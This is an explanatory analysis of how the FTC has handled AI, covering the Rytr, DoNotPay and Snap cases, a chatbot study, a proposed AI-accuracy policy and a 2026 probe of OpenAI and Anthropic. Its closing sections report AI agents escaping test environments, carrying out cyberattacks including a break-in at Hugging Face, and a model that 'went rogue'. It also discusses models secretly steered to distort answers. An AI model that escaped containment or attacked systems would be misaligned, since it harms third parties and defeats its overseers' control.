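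Holyoak's third complaint was that the FTC can use settlements to advance legal theories that a judge would probably reject, because a company that settles gives up the chance to argue its case in court. Other companies then read the settlements and change their behavior for fear of being next. This is a fair criticism of the Rytr settlement, and it applies equally to Bedoya's use of the Rite Aid order as a baseline for other companies. Holyoak also thought the ban went too far, because the FTC had shown at most that some customers might misuse a neutral service.

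### What the usage figures show

The usage figures, which Ferguson did not discuss in his dissent, are the best evidence against his view that the tool was an ordinary drafting aid. Even if the three groups of heavy users overlap, they generated more than 380,000 reviews between them. The subscriber with the replica handbags averaged over 1,260 a day, or almost one a minute. If the FTC counted each of three versions separately, that would still be more than 400 requests a day, far more than a shopper would need to review their own purchases.

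The lower figures are weaker evidence. Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had not said how long the 630 subscribers took to generate 100 or more drafts each. Someone who did so over two or three years could have been honest. But she conceded in a footnote that the high-volume examples seemed "likely to have been fake if used."

It is hard to think of an innocent reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies, and I suspect that many of them were posted online. But the FTC had the text of at least some drafts and could have searched for them on review sites. It did not report finding any, which is a serious gap in a case about harm to people who read reviews.

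The figures are also relevant to Ferguson's knowledge test. Rytr's own records showed what its heaviest users were generating, so the majority could have argued that the company had reason to know what they were doing. The majority did not make that argument. The dissenters were therefore probably right about the complaint as written, but the FTC may have been able to bring a better case.

A case built on the heaviest users would also have suggested a narrower remedy. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups had asked the FTC to add a requirement to the ban that Rytr restrict its output when a user was clearly generating reviews in bulk. Without the ban, that requirement would have partly met Holyoak's objection, because people writing a few honest reviews could have kept using the tool. The commission declined to add it, saying the ban was broad enough.

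### Why the commission cancelled the settlement

By December 2025, Ferguson and Meador were the only commissioners. They voted 2–0 on December 22 to set aside the Rytr order, according to the FTC. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The FTC can reopen an order on its own initiative when it decides the public interest requires it. Because Rytr consented, the commission could skip the usual 30-day response period.

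The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the legal reasoning of the two dissents. Ferguson and Meador accepted that a supplier can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. They found none of these in the complaint. In response to the usage figures, they said the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew of any illegal use or that anyone had published the reviews. On unfairness, they found no facts showing a likely injury and no proper weighing of benefits.

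One step in their argument is weak. They wrote that the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses, including an editable first draft of a review, but the paragraph they cited describes only a service that generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort." The earlier majority had considered this capability to be the tool's danger.

The AI Action Plan gave the commission a reason to revisit the Rytr case, but it added little to the legal argument. Ferguson had already reached his view of the law ten months before the plan came out. He and Meador reasoned that the order corrected no violation and had no benefit, so any burden it imposed was undue. They did not identify a product that Rytr or anyone else had abandoned because of the order.

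Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, defended the decision by saying that a technology is not illegal just because someone might misuse it. The software trade association had urged Khan to withdraw the settlement a year earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) quoted lawyers at Hogan Lovells, who wrote that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own only "a handful of times" in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

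Fake reviews remained illegal after the Rytr decision, so the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) overstated its effect by calling it "a green light for scammers." Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, a law firm's analysis, notes that about 30 minutes after the announcement the FTC said it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. But the decision does make it harder for the FTC to act against suppliers, because under the order's reasoning it would need evidence that the maker of a general-purpose tool knew, or had reason to know, what its customers were doing.

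### Agreement over DoNotPay

The FTC announced the Rytr case as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. The commissioners unanimously supported the other four. Three of those were against businesses that allegedly took people's money by falsely promising that AI-powered online stores would make them rich. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer."

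The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company claimed that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. According to the FTC, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming, without evidence, that it could substitute for a professional.

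Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that he was "happy to vote for this complaint" against DoNotPay. He noted that the company had attributed a flattering quotation to the Los Angeles Times when it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted. He saw the case as holding an AI company to the same standard of honesty as any other business, and he distinguished this from regulating AI as such, which he said Congress had not authorized.

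In the DoNotPay case, Khan joined Holyoak's concurrence, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). Holyoak argued that people will benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies claim about it. She and Ferguson both said they did not want to protect lawyers from cheaper competitors. The case was easier than Rytr because DoNotPay had made the claims itself, to its own customers, so the FTC did not need to predict what anyone else would do.

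### The Snap referral

In the last days before Trump took office, the commissioners also disagreed over My AI, a chatbot that Snap had added to its Snapchat app in 2023. On January 16, 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) mentions "risks and harms to young users" but does not describe them. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC must send a case to the Justice Department when it wants civil penalties or believes a company has violated a settlement.

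The FTC recorded the vote to issue the public statement as 3–0, not 3–2, with Ferguson and Holyoak absent. Bloomberg Law reported that all three Democrats also voted for the referral itself.

*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) says that he did not take part in the "farcical closed meeting" but opposed the complaint. He argued that it rested on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted directly with the First Amendment. He gave no details because the complaint was secret, but promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it. Without the complaint, outsiders cannot judge whether he was right. Although he opposed this complaint, he had urged Congress in September to protect children online by letting parents see their children's messages and prohibit their accounts.

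The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported that two commissioners opposed the referral, but Holyoak's published objection was to the process. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she said she had voted against holding the meeting and abstained from everything decided there. By her count, the commission had voted on more than 30 matters since January 1, and she thought an outgoing majority should not rush cases through four days before a new administration arrived. In his own statement on the meeting, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson warned the Democrats that the incoming majority would carry out Trump's agenda "with equal vigor."

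### AI votes from September 2024 to January 2025

Several of the commission's AI votes in these months were unanimous. According to the FTC, both Republicans dissented from research summaries on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices for individual shoppers. But they voted with the Democrats to publish the report on AI partnerships, except for one chapter.

| Announced | Matter | Vote |
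|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2024 | Social media report, including a section on AI | Published, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting in part |
| September 25, 2024 | DoNotPay complaint and proposed settlement | 5–0 |
| September 25, 2024 | Ascend Ecom lawsuit over AI-powered online stores | 5–0 |
| September 25, 2024 | Ecommerce Empire Builders lawsuit over similar claims | 5–0 |
| September 25, 2024 | Rytr complaint and proposed settlement | 3–2 |
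| December 2024 | Final Rytr order | 3–2 |
| January 16, 2025 | Public statement on the Snap referral | 3–0, with Ferguson and Holyoak absent |
| January 17, 2025 | AI partnerships report | 5–0, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting from one chapter |
| January 2025 | Surveillance pricing research summaries | Released, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting |

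## What have Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador done about AI since 2025?

The Republican commissioners kept the part of the Democrats' program that they had voted for. The FTC still sues companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, as it did with DoNotPay. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes a later case against Air AI over claims about a conversational product for customer service. Ferguson and Meador dropped the theory behind the Rytr order. The FTC has also questioned chatbot companies about children's safety, proposed to treat hidden ideological slant in AI answers as deception, and opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

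### Shared views and separate interests

Ferguson testified in April 2026 that the FTC should not be an all-purpose AI regulator. He had long wanted the agency to enforce existing law when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not," as quoted by the website Shadow AI Watch. Under that approach, the FTC can sue a company that lies about how safe its chatbot is, but it does not set a safety standard for every chatbot. Holyoak had joined his January 2025 statement warning against regulating early, so she agreed with him on at least that point.

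Meador is an antitrust lawyer who previously worked for the FTC, the Justice Department and Republican Senator Mike Lee. He also favors going case by case, according to Shadow AI Watch, though the site is anonymous and gives little detail. This approach avoids writing rules for products that may soon change, but companies have to work out what the law requires from other companies' settlements, as Holyoak complained about the Rytr case.

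Meador differs most from the other two in his interest in competition law. He wants the FTC to make more use of its own power over unfair methods of competition, as Khan did, because it can cover some conduct that the other antitrust laws miss. That power could matter for deals like those in the AI partnerships study.

Holyoak's main AI concern in 2025 was children. She left that November, before the commission cancelled the Rytr order and proposed its policy on AI answers. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador never split in the main AI votes described here, so they differed mostly in what they chose to write and talk about.

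### The study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC opened a 6(b) study of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Instagram's owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC wanted to know:

- how they make money from users' engagement with the chatbots
- how they develop and approve the chatbots' characters
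- how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to reduce it, especially for children
- what they tell users and parents about the risks and about data collection
- how they enforce age limits and their other rules
- how they use or share personal information from the conversations

The vote was 3–0. Ferguson said the FTC should consider how chatbots affect children while making sure the United States kept its lead in AI. In a separate statement, Holyoak cited reports of alarming conversations between chatbots and young users, and reports that employees had warned that their companies were doing too little to protect those users. Meador wrote in his own statement that chatbots were products like any other and that their makers had to obey consumer protection law. He wanted the FTC to act if later investigations found violations.

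Eight months earlier, Ferguson had opposed the complaint over Snap's chatbot, and Holyoak had objected to the meeting where the Commission approved its referral. The study let them question Snap about a similar subject without committing to a case.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study. That is not unusually slow. The AI partnerships study took a year, and the social media report of September 2024 came almost four years after the FTC ordered companies to supply information. But chatbots change quickly, so a report based on how they worked in 2025 will be less useful the longer it takes.

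### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the order gave the agency 90 days. Ferguson and Meador approved a proposed policy statement 2–0, and the FTC (2026) released it on July 1, nearly seven months after the order, asking for comments by July 31.

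The FTC concludes from AI companies' marketing that people reasonably expect an AI system to try to give them the best answer it can. PPC Land reports that the agency cites Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion." To show how much people rely on the answers, the FTC cites a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking, which it took secondhand from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. Even if the figure is right, it shows that people trust the answers but doesn't establish what they believe the company has promised.

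The FTC then considers a company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal, such as a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices." For example, a user might ask how many women worked as engineers in 1900 and get an inflated number because the developer wanted a fairer picture of the past. If the developer had advertised the system as accurate, the FTC would say it had deceived the user.

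The FTC does not treat ordinary hallucinations, meaning errors that come from a model's technical limits, as deception in themselves. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates. Deception law is about misleading claims, so a company that admits its model makes mistakes has not misled anyone about them, even though a user who relies on a wrong answer suffers the same harm whatever caused the error.

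A company can also pursue goals other than accuracy if it clearly tells people so. The FTC would not accept a sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be.

### Colorado's law

The last step is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FTC Act does not expressly displace state laws, but courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's reasoning that a law conflicts with Section 5 if it "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers". Under that reasoning, a company could not defend a secret distortion by saying that a state had required it.

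The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group even without intent to discriminate. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC worries that a developer subject to such a law might quietly alter its system's answers about people such as job applicants or borrowers to reduce its risk of being sued.

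Colorado had already replaced that version when the FTC published its proposal. xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. A federal court told Colorado's attorney general not to enforce it while the case continued. In May the legislature passed a new law that focuses on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each. In a footnote, the FTC acknowledged that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but said the new version raised many of the same concerns. One is that an AI company might be held responsible for discrimination by its customers, which resembles Ferguson's objection in the Rytr case.

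No final version of the policy had appeared by December 5, 2026, and no court has yet ruled on the preemption theory.

### Would the policy hold up?

A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the policy. They shared the agency's concern about accuracy but said the agency had wrongly assumed that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. They have a good point. In Slaughter's example of the algorithm that chose patients for extra care, correcting the racial bias also made the algorithm better at finding the sickest patients. A developer that fixes a flaw like that to comply with Colorado's law gives its customers a more accurate product. Avoiding a disparate impact might make other systems less accurate, and the FTC's concern would make more sense in those cases.

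The FTC's own policy creates another problem for the preemption argument. If a company can avoid deception by disclosing its goals, it can usually obey both Section 5 and the state law. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool could adjust the scores to satisfy Colorado's law and tell employers it had done so, since the law would not require secrecy. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might reply that such laws still obstruct the purpose of Section 5 because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. But if full disclosure is that hard, the disclosure option in the FTC's policy would not help companies much either.

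The digital-rights group EFF (2026) also questions the agency's authority, arguing that the policy goes beyond Section 5 and cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The FTC has a strong case when a company has advertised accuracy and secretly done the opposite, because it would apply the same test as in DoNotPay. Its case is weaker when it infers a promise that the company never stated. Arnold & Porter expects companies to dispute that inference and to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives."

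The free-speech objection is harder to answer. EFF says the policy would have the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that this judgment would depend on viewpoint. The International Center for Law & Economics, which had also criticized Khan's essay on AI, told the agency that its focus on ideology reached "speech that may receive the highest degree of First Amendment protection," CyberScoop reported. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, asked the FTC to adopt the policy in full, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to favor liberal values. Its support shows why critics fear that the FTC might pick targets by their politics, though it doesn't prove that the agency would.

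The FTC has not formally answered these comments because the policy is not final. Arnold & Porter expects it to say that the policy covers only misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument would work for a company's advertising but less well for a chatbot's answers, because the FTC would first have to decide which of them were distorted. Deciding this is fairly easy for the engineers of 1900, since there are historical records to check, but a question about whether a tax is fair has no accurate answer to compare with the chatbot's.

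In the Rytr case in 2024, Ferguson accepted that the government can punish misleading commercial speech, but he objected to a theory that would restrict a tool people also used for honest writing. A case about a false claim of accuracy would be consistent with that position, but a case that depended on whether the FTC considered a chatbot's views ideological would not, because it would pressure the developer to change lawful answers. The policy allows both kinds of case. PPC Land notes that the FTC did not say where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

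Ferguson also offers less evidence than he demanded from the Democrats. He and Meador cancelled the Rytr order partly because the FTC had not alleged that anyone published the reviews. In their own proposal, they accuse no company of secret steering and write only that one "could be tempted" to do it. A policy statement needs less proof than a complaint because it punishes nobody, but EFF warned that this one's vagueness would let officials informally pressure developers.

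A later commission could also use the theory for other purposes. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* that an administration more favorable to regulation might apply the preemption argument in reverse. Democrats could, for example, accuse a company of deception if it advertised a chatbot as truth-seeking but secretly trained it to give conservative answers.

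### Who answers for an AI agent?

By September 2026 Ferguson was spending more of his time on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running software or using websites. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

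Ferguson set out his view of AI agents at a Reuters event on September 25, which Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP describes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson thought that talking about agents as if they were people helped companies avoid responsibility for what they had caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story," meaning records of what an agent did and who authorized it. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a federal record-keeping standard in practice. That seems premature, because Ferguson was speaking at a conference and the commission has not adopted such a requirement. But a company under investigation would clearly be better off with good records.

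Ferguson said Congress might consider a new law if consumer protection and product liability law proved insufficient, but he did not ask for one. He added that Congress should not then listen only to established companies. The following week, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee about a possible gap in hacking laws, which he said were poorly suited to agents, though he agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. The main federal hacking law applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer, which is difficult to show when nobody told the agent to break in. Section 5 does not require intent, so the FTC could have an easier case than a prosecutor if it could show deception or an injury to consumers.

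Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The companies wanted the exemptions so that they could agree on limits to AI development, which competitors normally could not do without risking an antitrust case. His suspicion fits his earlier warning that regulation would entrench the largest companies. But the two requests are consistent, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and either a law or an agreement could solve that problem. An agreement could also protect the companies from new rivals, so an antitrust official has good reason to be wary of it.

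### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. That incident therefore did not prompt the investigation, though it may have influenced what the agency asked for later.

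The FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations. The other details come from one unnamed source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make executives testify. The agency had not announced a complaint or a settlement by December 5.

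Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. AI developers had made safety commitments at the White House shortly before, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC could act against a company that broke them. A company that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the safeguard.

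### Does this fit the Rytr dissent?

Much of the FTC's inquiry is consistent with Ferguson's earlier positions. In 2024 he objected to holding Rytr responsible for what its customers might write. But the agents that escaped from tests were under the control of the companies that built them, so those companies would answer for their own conduct. The FTC's request for marketing documents also suggests it may be looking for false claims about safety, and Ferguson supported that kind of case against DoNotPay.

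It is less clear what he would do about an agent that belongs to a customer. If the customer tells it to break into a website, his comparison with a tool suggests the customer is responsible. If it breaks in without instructions, the comparison doesn't settle who is responsible. The knowledge test from his Rytr dissent works better here. If he extended it to harms other than deception, developers who had seen their own agents attack websites would find it harder to say they had no reason to expect such attacks.

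The larger change is in Ferguson's attitude to timing. In the Rytr case, he thought uncertainty about AI was a reason for the FTC to hold back. He now leads a broad investigation into the leading AI companies while the technology is still changing fast. An investigation is a smaller step than the order he opposed, because it can end without an accusation. The incidents also gave him evidence of real attacks, although the FTC had opened its inquiry before at least one of them.

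If the FTC brings an unfairness case, it will have to show a likely and substantial injury to consumers. A break-in at a site for developers is plainly harmful, but the FTC may struggle to show which consumers it hurt and how. OpenAI's lawyers could quote Holyoak's Rytr dissent on the need for evidence of injury, along with the 2025 order in which Ferguson and Meador adopted much of her reasoning.
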